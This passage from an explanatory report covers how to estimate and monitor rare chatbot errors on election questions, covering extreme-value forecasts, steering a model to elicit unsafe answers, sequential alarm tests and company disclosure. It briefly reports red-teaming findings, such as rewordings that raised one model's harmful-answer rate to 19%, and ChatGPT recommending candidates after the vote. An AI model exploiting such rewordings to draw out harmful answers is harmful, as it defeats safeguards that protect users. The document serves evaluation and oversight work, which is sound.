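5. Convert this score back to a probability: p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in large samples. For many kinds of data, the largest value follows a Gumbel distribution, whose tail is nearly straight on this scale. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect this for language models but don't prove it.

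Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 questions, and it fails the tenth-worst question once in 1,000 answers and the worst once in 100. If p is the failure rate, −log p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6, between the top 1% of questions and the top 0.1%. If this trend continues, −log p falls by another third each time the number of questions grows tenfold. The model would then fail the worst of 10,000 questions about 5% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 13% of the time.

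The researchers tested the method on four Claude models, using up to 100,000 machine-written requests for each of 19 kinds of dangerous information. Most forecasts used between 100 and 1,000 requests. The table compares the accuracy of these forecasts with that of a simpler method, which fits a log-normal distribution to all the test questions instead of fitting a line to the ten worst. The table gives the paper's average logarithmic errors as factors, so 10 means a forecast was typically ten times too high or too low.

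| Forecast | Extreme value method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of the worst question | 50 | 250 |
| Share of questions that often fail | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 20 | 330 |

The extreme value method is clearly better, but a factor of 50 is still large. About 72% of its forecasts for the worst question were within a factor of ten, so some of the others must have missed by much more. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Each forecast also relies on only ten questions, which makes it sensitive to which questions happened to be in the test.

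The method did better with less hostile inputs. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then measured how likely the same model was to choose a harmful option in multiple-choice questions. The method's forecasts of the highest probability were off by five percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. When no instructions in the test had pushed the probability above 50%, the errors were 14 points and 18 points respectively.

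The last row of the table covers failures that build up over many questions. If question i has failure probability pᵢ and people ask each question once, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ). For a set of 100,000 questions that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure, this chance is 63%.

Voting questions raise two problems for these forecasts. First, a chatbot that relies on an outdated fact may be wrong nearly every time, so even a small test can contain a question with a failure rate close to 100%. Forecasting the worst question's failure rate would then add nothing, and it would be more useful to estimate the share of questions that often fail. Second, if the grader wrongly flags 1% of good answers, every safe question will appear to fail about once in 100 answers, which hides any question with a lower failure rate.

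### Making rare answers more common

A tester who repeats a question needs tens of thousands of answers to measure a failure that occurs once in 10,000. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) instead collect answers from an altered copy of the model that fails more often, then correct the estimated failure rate for the alteration.

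They create the copy by changing the model's internal activity as it writes, which makes unsafe answers more likely. They can also blend the copy with the original, or let the copy write only the first few words. After trying various settings on some of the questions, they choose the one that should produce the most stable estimates. The estimated failure rate for a question is:

(1/k) × Σ hᵢ × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

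Here k is the number of answers, and hᵢ is 1 if answer xᵢ is a failure and 0 otherwise. The original model writes that answer with probability p(xᵢ), and the altered model writes it with probability q(xᵢ). This is importance weighting again, applied to answers instead of questions.

For example, suppose the original model gives one particular wrong answer once in 10,000 answers, while the altered copy gives it 20% of the time. Each wrong answer from the copy then counts as 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005, of a failure. In 500 answers, the copy would produce about 100 wrong ones, so the estimated failure rate would be 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or one in 10,000. With 500 answers from the original model, the tester would have a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

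Angell and colleagues tested the method on five open models and 313 harmful requests, using 10,000 ordinary answers per request as a reference. They report estimates similar to those from ordinary sampling, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also tried 20 harmless but leading questions that could prompt two of the models to invent facts. The method was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was generally larger for rarer failures.

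In the 10,000-answer runs, the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from 1.6% with one answer each to 74.0% with 10,000. False alarms could account for some of this increase. If a grader wrongly flagged one in every 10,000 harmless answers, 63% of requests that got only harmless answers would still appear to fail at least once. But for Olmo-3-7B, only 17.9% of requests ever produced a flagged answer, so the grader's false-alarm rate must have been much lower, at least for that model.

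The researchers had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each without changing their meaning. For one request, the worst rewording raised the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from less than one in a million to 19%. If answers to voting questions are similarly sensitive to wording, a test that uses only one wording for each question could miss serious errors.

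The researchers then used some of the rewordings to predict the risk from the rest. If F(τ) is the share of test questions with a failure probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new questions exceeds τ is:

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If 1% of test questions exceed the threshold, the chance that at least one of 100 new questions will exceed it is 63%. The predictions were close to the results, but this was probably an easy check. The researchers describe splitting the rewordings at random, so almost every request would have had versions in both groups. Questions prompted by an event may have no such counterpart in the test. The formula also gives a risk of zero if no test question exceeds the threshold, whereas the method of Jones and colleagues can extrapolate beyond the test.

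Outsiders can't use the altered-copy method on ChatGPT or Gemini because it requires access to the model's internal workings, but a company could use it on its own chatbot. If the chatbot searches the web, the company would have to give the original and the copy the same search results, because different results could also change the answer.

### What an event changes

Jones and colleagues say that they studied growth in the number of queries, not a change in their distribution, and that data from a trial release can't account for shifts over time. Their forecasts therefore cover what happens if people ask 100 times as many questions of the same kinds, but an event that causes a surge also changes the kinds of questions people ask.

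The method can handle some changes in the query mix. Suppose all the riskiest questions in the invented test of 1,000 are about voting, and voting questions become five times as common in election week. Each high score is then five times as common, which raises b by log 5 and leaves the slope a unchanged. Forecasting the worst of 100,000 election-week questions is the same as forecasting the worst of 500,000 ordinary ones, so the predicted failure probability rises from 13% to 21%.

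The method can't predict a change in the failure probabilities. If a court moves a deadline, the chatbot might go from getting a question wrong once in 1,000 times to getting it wrong almost every time the next day. The tester would have to re-estimate the probability for every question whose right answer has changed, and for other questions if the company has updated the model or the available web pages have changed. Angell and colleagues' results suggest wording the test questions the way people are asking them that week. The tester would also need to recheck the grader's false-alarm rate.

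An error that affects everyone in a state may be rare among all answers but common among answers to one question, so a tester who knows what to ask can find it with few questions. If a chatbot gives a false deadline at least 10% of the time, a tester who asks about that deadline 30 times has a 96% chance of seeing the error. During an event, a tester should start with a list of recently changed rules and ask about each one several dozen times, in different wordings, before trying to measure the overall rate of serious errors.

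### Weighting errors by consequence

To count serious errors more heavily, a tester can give each one a cost cᵢ and calculate the average cost per answer:

(1/N) × Σ cᵢyᵢ

If a false deadline has a weight of 100 and a misspelled name has a weight of 1, one false deadline counts as much as 100 misspelled names. When every error has a weight of 1, the formula gives the ordinary error rate.

In a test by the AI Democracy Projects (2024), experts rated answers for harmfulness separately from accuracy and judged 40% of them harmful, according to PBS. But a harm rating doesn't show how many misspelled names are as bad as one false deadline.

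People can reasonably disagree about such weights even when they agree on the facts. One approach is to estimate how likely an answer is to make someone lose the chance to vote. By this standard, a false deadline matters less if most people check it elsewhere, but nobody knows exactly how many do. One objection is that the people least likely to check are often those with the least time or experience, and an average hides the harm to them.

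Another dispute is whether to count harm to voters or harm to the election. Errors in a close race should count more than errors in a safe district if the aim is to protect the result, but they should count the same if every voter has an equal claim to correct information. Counting them equally seems better for judging a chatbot as a public source of information, although a company with only a few hours to fix errors might still start with those that affect the most people.

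The weight given to serious errors can change which chatbot looks better. Suppose chatbot A makes minor errors in 2% of its answers and serious ones in 0.1%, while chatbot B makes minor errors in 1% and serious ones in 0.3%. B has the lower overall error rate (1.3% versus 2.1%), but A does better if a serious error counts as more than five minor ones. A tester can report the minor and serious error rates along with this threshold, so readers who disagree about the weights can still use the results.

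Large weights also make the results less precise. If 10,000 answers contain 400 minor errors and one serious error with a weight of 100, the weighted total is 500, and one more serious error would raise it to 600. To reduce this uncertainty, the tester has to grade more answers in the categories where serious errors occur. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) shows that when a rare group's weight rises in proportion to its rarity, and results vary equally within both groups, the best plan is to sample the same number of cases from the rare group and the common one. Voting questions that make up 0.1% of the total would then have a weight of 999 and receive half of all the grading.

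## Monitoring live traffic during an event

A company that runs a chatbot can see the questions people ask during an event and the answers they receive, so it can measure the error rate directly instead of forecasting it from ordinary weeks. It has to grade a random sample of live answers every day and decide when a rise in the error rate is large enough to act on.

### Sampling and grading live answers

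Suppose people ask a chatbot one million voting questions a day, and the company has time to grade 100 of the answers. Software picks out the voting questions, as in sampling by category, and the company draws 100 of them at random. The sample reflects what people are asking that day, including questions nobody anticipated. It also avoids a weakness of fixed lists, because if thousands of people ask about the same deadline, that question appears in the sample roughly in proportion to how often people ask it, and each draw still counts as an independent answer.

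Graders need a list of correct facts that shows when each one took effect, since a court can move a deadline during the day. If staff enter a ruling late, some answers will already have the wrong grade, so the company should save all graded answers and have graders recheck them when the list changes.

### How long a rise goes unnoticed

Suppose the chatbot normally gets 14% of voting questions wrong, or 140,000 a day, and one morning the rate rises to 20%, adding 60,000 wrong answers a day. If the company knows the ordinary rate and tests once, it needs about 230 graded answers for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. (The earlier figure of 290 was for a test that can also detect a fall.) If the company grades 100 answers a day, this takes 2.3 days, during which the chatbot gives about 140,000 extra wrong answers.

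The table gives the same calculation for smaller and larger rises.

| Error rate rises from 14% to | Graded answers needed | Time at 100 a day | Extra wrong answers by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 870 | 8.7 days | 260,000 |
| 20% | 230 | 2.3 days | 140,000 |
| 30% | 36 | 9 hours | 57,000 |

Smaller rises in the error rate lead to more extra wrong answers before anyone notices them. Doubling a rise doubles the extra wrong answers per day, but it cuts the number of grades needed to detect the rise to roughly a quarter.

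If the company graded 1,000 answers a day, the delay in detecting a rise to 20% would fall to five and a half hours, and the system would give about 14,000 extra wrong answers in that time. If each answer takes five minutes to check, the company would need about ten full-time graders instead of one. Machine grading could replace some of this work. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies prediction-powered inference to this kind of monitoring. The method corrects machine grades with a smaller number of human ones.

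### Why daily tests give false alarms

The figures above assume a single test, but a company watching an election would probably test every day. If the chatbot never changes and each day's test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%.

The company could instead pool all the answers since monitoring began. Successive tests then share most of their data, so the chance of a false alarm grows more slowly, but it keeps growing. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) points out that an ordinary test repeated indefinitely will eventually raise a false alarm about a stable model.

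*Who Drifted* (2026) tested a method it describes as the industry default, a significance test on a moving window of recent results. On two datasets, the method gave false alarms in 75% and 67% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

One remedy is to divide the 5% among the 30 daily tests, so that each has a 0.17% chance of a false alarm. But with 100 answers, a test this strict would detect a rise to 20% on only about 15% of days, compared with about half for the ordinary test. The correction is also stricter than necessary for pooled data because it ignores the overlap between tests.

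### How sequential tests work

A sequential test limits the chance of a false alarm no matter how often the operator checks the results. A simple version uses a running score that starts at 1. In the invented example, each wrong answer multiplies the score by 0.20/0.14, or 1.43, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.80/0.86, or 0.93. The company raises the alarm if the score reaches 20.

If the error rate is still 14%, the average multiplier is:

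0.14 × (0.20/0.14) + 0.86 × (0.80/0.86) = 1

The score therefore does not grow on average. A theorem by Jean Ville implies that such a score has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the error rate has risen to 20%, the score typically grows by about 1.4% per answer and reaches 20 after about 230 answers on average. The single test needs about as many answers, but here the company can check the score after each one.

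This score is a form of the test that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. It requires the operator to choose two error rates in advance, and the company may know neither. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test that needs only a graded sample from the ordinary period:

1. Calculate an upper limit, U, for the ordinary error rate.
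2. Choose a tolerance, ε, for rises too small to matter.
3. After each new grade, calculate a lower limit, L, for the average error rate since monitoring began.
4. Raise the alarm if L > U + ε.

The lower limit comes from a confidence sequence, a series of limits that are all valid at once with a chosen probability, whereas an ordinary margin of error is valid only for a sample size chosen in advance. The test also allows the error rate to drift during the event, as long as the answers are independent.

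This extra generality makes the alarm slower. Suppose the company graded 2,000 answers in the ordinary period and found 14% wrong, so U is about 15.5%. With a tolerance of two points, L has to exceed 17.5%. If the true rate is now 20%, the margin of error has to shrink to 2.5 points. An ordinary margin of error would need about 980 answers to do that, and a confidence sequence would need more because it is wider. At 100 answers a day, the alarm would typically take well over ten days. Grading more answers before the event would lower U and shorten the wait.

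### When to start the test

Sequential tests can be slow to detect a rise if they start long before it. After 30 days at 14% and three days at 20%, the average since the start is only 14.5%. The running score would have shrunk so much in the first 30 days that reaching a score of 20 would typically take about another month.

The solution Podkopaev and Ramdas describe is to keep starting new tests and raise the alarm when any of them reaches its limit. Because this continues indefinitely, one of the tests will eventually give a false alarm. The operator therefore controls the average time until a false alarm rather than the chance of ever having one.

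If the company starts one test a day and each has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, the first false alarm will come after at least 20 days on average. Raising the alarm score from 20 to 200 extends this to at least 200 days. But detecting a rise in the error rate to 20% would then take about 400 checked answers, or four days, and the company would send out about 240,000 extra wrong answers. A company that can investigate alarms easily should probably accept more false ones.

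*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) combines tests in a different way and shows that the expected delay of its method is also shorter when the rise in errors is larger.

### New models, new grading and small states

A company may update its chatbot during an event. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) notes that earlier sequential monitors of this kind covered only one fixed model. Its method, for systems that answer from retrieved documents, tests whether every version has stayed within its own permitted error rate, so the operator can replace the model without losing the limit on false alarms.

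The grader can also change. *Who Drifted* tracks the grader with a separate stream of anchor items, much like the saved answers that a tester can mix into later rounds. Its sequential test detected every change in the grader that was detectable with the anchor items available. An older method, tuned to give few false alarms, detected a slight increase in the grader's leniency in only 8% of runs on one dataset and 40% on the other.

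An operator can also monitor each category separately. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists subgroup error rates and user corrections among the things to track. But small categories provide little data. With a separate test for each of 50 states, the alarm score has to be 1,000 instead of 20 to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. Detecting a rise in one state's error rate from 14% to 20% would then take about 520 graded answers, or 260 days if the company grades two answers per state per day.

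If a court ruling pushed one state's error rate to 50%, a score designed to detect that rise would need about 20 answers, which would still take ten days to collect. To monitor single states, the company would do better to ask its own chatbot about each deadline several times a day and use the random sample only for the national rate.

### Signals that need no grading

Grading is slow, so an operator may prefer to watch complaints, thumbs-down ratings or the number of questions. These signals can mislead when conditions change, as two systems from medicine show.

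Google Flu Trends used search queries to estimate how many Americans were seeing doctors with flu-like illness, about two weeks before official figures were available. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer et al., 2014) found that Flu Trends' estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Flu Trends had also missed the 2009 flu pandemic, which began outside the usual season. The paper suggested that Google's changes to its search engine were partly responsible for the overestimates. The engine had begun to recommend related searches and to suggest diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms, which could have led people without flu to search for it. A simple forecast from the delayed official figures was more accurate than Flu Trends, and combining the two was more accurate still.

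A chatbot company could make the same mistake with complaints. If it moved the thumbs-down button or the news covered a chatbot's errors, complaints could rise while accuracy stayed the same. The success of the combined forecast suggests that the company could use a small number of carefully graded answers to recalibrate the faster signal from complaints. But Google could not check whether the people searching had flu, while a chatbot company has the answers it wants to judge, so it has less reason to rely on an indirect signal.

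The second system estimates hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the risk is high. Wong and colleagues (2021) counted its alerts in 24 US hospitals as COVID-19 arrived. Daily alerts rose 43% while the number of patients fell 35%, so there were about 2.2 times as many alerts per patient. Hospitals had postponed planned operations, which left them with sicker patients on average, and COVID-19 can cause some of the same signs as sepsis. We can't tell from the number of alerts alone how many were false.

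Software that flags suspicious election prompts could similarly produce many more flags during an election just because people ask more about voting. Staff would then have to review them when they had the least time. But a chatbot's accuracy is easier to check, because a grader can usually look up a registration deadline in minutes, while doctors can disagree about whether a patient has sepsis.

A change in the query mix isn't a reliable warning either. According to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), about 0.51% of US conversations on its consumer app concerned elections or voting in one week before the election. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) puts the share on Election Day at more than 5%, about ten times as high. An alarm based on the mix would have gone off in November whether or not accuracy had changed. For this reason, Podkopaev and Ramdas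 argue that a monitor should ignore changes that don't make a model's results substantially worse.

The surge also means that monitors can sample fewer conversations to find the relevant ones. A random sample of 2,000 conversations would have contained about ten on elections or voting at the October rate and more than 100 on Election Day.

### What developers test

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), published in April, reports results for two models.

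| Test | What counts as success | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 election requests | Declining 300 harmful requests and helping with 300 legitimate ones | 100% | 99.8% |
| Simulated influence campaigns | Responding appropriately over several messages | 94% | 90% |
| More than 600 questions about the midterms | Starting a web search | 92% | 95% |
| Prompts from across the political spectrum | Treating opposing views equally well | 95% | 96% |

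None of these scores measures factual accuracy. The first test assesses whether Claude follows Anthropic's usage policy, so Claude could pass it while giving someone last year's registration deadline, because it would still be helping with a legitimate request. The same answer could pass the search test, since a search may lead to an outdated page. The search test shows only that Claude usually looked for current information, which doesn't establish Anthropic's conclusion that users are "consistently routed to up-to-date information."

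IFPG's finding that Claude gave wrong or outdated information on about a third of voting questions in October therefore doesn't contradict a near-perfect policy score in April. The models may also have changed between the two measurements.

Outside experts working with Anthropic graded answers about election administration and found that a previous version of Claude sometimes gave outdated information about voter registration. Repeating a similar test every week of a campaign and publishing the results would be more useful to voters than another policy score.

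Both companies also set up election "war rooms" before the midterms. Head Topics' *OpenAI and Anthropic build election war rooms to fight AI disinformation* reports that more than a dozen people at OpenAI worked around the clock in San Francisco, examining prompts that software had flagged as attempts to create false election material. Parks (2026), in *OpenAI starts election 'war room' to monitor products during midterm races*, says the aim was to prevent misuse and rogue behavior by the models. A team reviewing flagged prompts would have little reason to look at an honest question about a deadline, even if the model answered it incorrectly.

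### Measurements from real conversations

OpenAI has shown that a company can measure how its model handles rare, sensitive conversations with real users. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that a model update had reduced unsatisfactory replies in conversations about psychosis or mania by 65%. OpenAI warned that small differences in method can greatly change the results for such rare conversations.

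The company has also described replaying past conversations, with identifying details removed, and having a new model write the last reply. It could grade these replies for accuracy before releasing the model. To prepare for a November election, a company could replay conversations from the days before a primary, because those from an ordinary week would have a different mix of questions.

In Anthropic's October analysis of a sample of 250,000 conversations, requests that broke the company's election rules made up about 0.002%. That is about five conversations, or fewer if part of the sample came from outside the United States. With only five cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.0006% to 0.005% because of chance alone, before allowing for mistakes by the software that sorted the conversations. Weekly samples of this size could not reliably show whether misuse had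 doubled from one week to the next.

### A chatbot that changed after the vote

Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy compared ChatGPT's answers just before and just after the midterms (*What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, CITP Blog, 2026). For the first round, from 31 October to 3 November, 160 people in five states with close Senate races installed a browser extension that asked ChatGPT questions through their own accounts. The researchers repeated the round with 167 people from 11 to 14 November.

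CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) reports that in the first round, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in two of 576 answers (0.3%) to people who asked how to vote. A week after the vote, it did so in 34 of 616 answers (5.5%). The share of such answers that cited Democracy Works, the nonprofit whose voting information OpenAI had arranged to use, fell from 78% before the election to zero afterward.

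The researchers put the second set of questions in the past tense ("Who should I have voted for?"), so they can't tell whether ChatGPT reacted to the wording or to the end of the election. They also measured political slant and sources rather than accuracy. Still, the results suggest a test in mid-November could be a poor substitute for one on Election Day, because some safeguards may apply only while people can still vote.

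The study also shows that outsiders can test the consumer app with the accounts people normally use. ChatGPT's answers differed slightly in slant depending on whether its memory was on, and a test through a developer interface or a new account would miss that difference. But the researchers chose the questions themselves, so their method doesn't show what other users were asking.

### What outsiders can learn about traffic

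Companies publish usage data only in the form they choose. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," Stanford researcher Anka Reuel says in Guo's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*. Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, a public platform that collects and analyzes real AI conversations.

In 2026, Anthropic tried a more open arrangement, letting three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the nonprofit METR, design studies of about 250,000 conversations each. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the researchers wrote questions about each conversation, Claude answered them, and the researchers received only counts and descriptions of groups of similar conversations. Anthropic could review the work for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and details that would help people break its rules,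 but it could not otherwise block findings it disliked.

This arrangement could measure errors in answers about elections. Outside researchers could supply the correct registration deadlines and ask whether each answer about registration gave the right one. The company would return the number of right and wrong answers without sharing any text. Since Claude would be grading answers from Claude, people inside the company would also have to check a sample.

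Several features of the pilot would make it hard to use for monitoring an event, however. It began in February and published its data in August, which is far too slow for an event. Each study was limited to a single period, and Anthropic's privacy analysis did not cover following conversations over time. The results left out any group of conversations with too few users, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum substantially. Questions about one state's ballot signatures could easily fall below it.

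Anthropic also warns against estimating how common harms are from the descriptions of groups. If researchers ask Claude to find a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however minor. To measure how often something happens, the company recommends fixed categories, including one for "nothing notable."

### The case for disclosure and the objections

During an event, a company could publish a weekly table with the share of questions that were about voting, the number of answers it graded, the percentages of those answers that were wrong or could mislead a voter, and the date it last checked the facts. Testers could then weight their own questions to match what people ask, and election officials could see which rules needed a public correction. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* likewise says that judging whether people get good answers about politics requires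 more detailed data than the public index provides.

Privacy is the most serious objection to publishing error figures when the numbers are small. A report of three wrong answers about one county's ballots might help someone identify a voter. The objection is much weaker for national totals. Under Anthropic's privacy standard, facts about large groups of anonymous users are not privacy harms, and neither are findings that make the company look bad. A national error rate for voting questions would fall into both categories. Companies could limit state figures to states where enough people had asked about voting.

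Disclosure could also help people who spread false claims, because they would know which rumors a company's chatbot was repeating and could push those. The company could publish the overall error rate immediately and hold back the details until it had fixed the errors. Someone could also plant questions to distort the results. Anthropic considers this impractical in its research program, partly because outsiders learn the sampling period only afterward. With continuous monitoring, outsiders would know the period in advance, so a company would need to limit how much any one account could contribute to the results.

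Companies also have a commercial reason not to publish error rates. The first to do so would look worse than competitors that published nothing, especially if its grader was strict. This is a good reason for several companies to publish on the same day, using the same definition of an error. It would not justify withholding the numbers from election officials, who could use them privately to correct a false deadline while people still had time to register.
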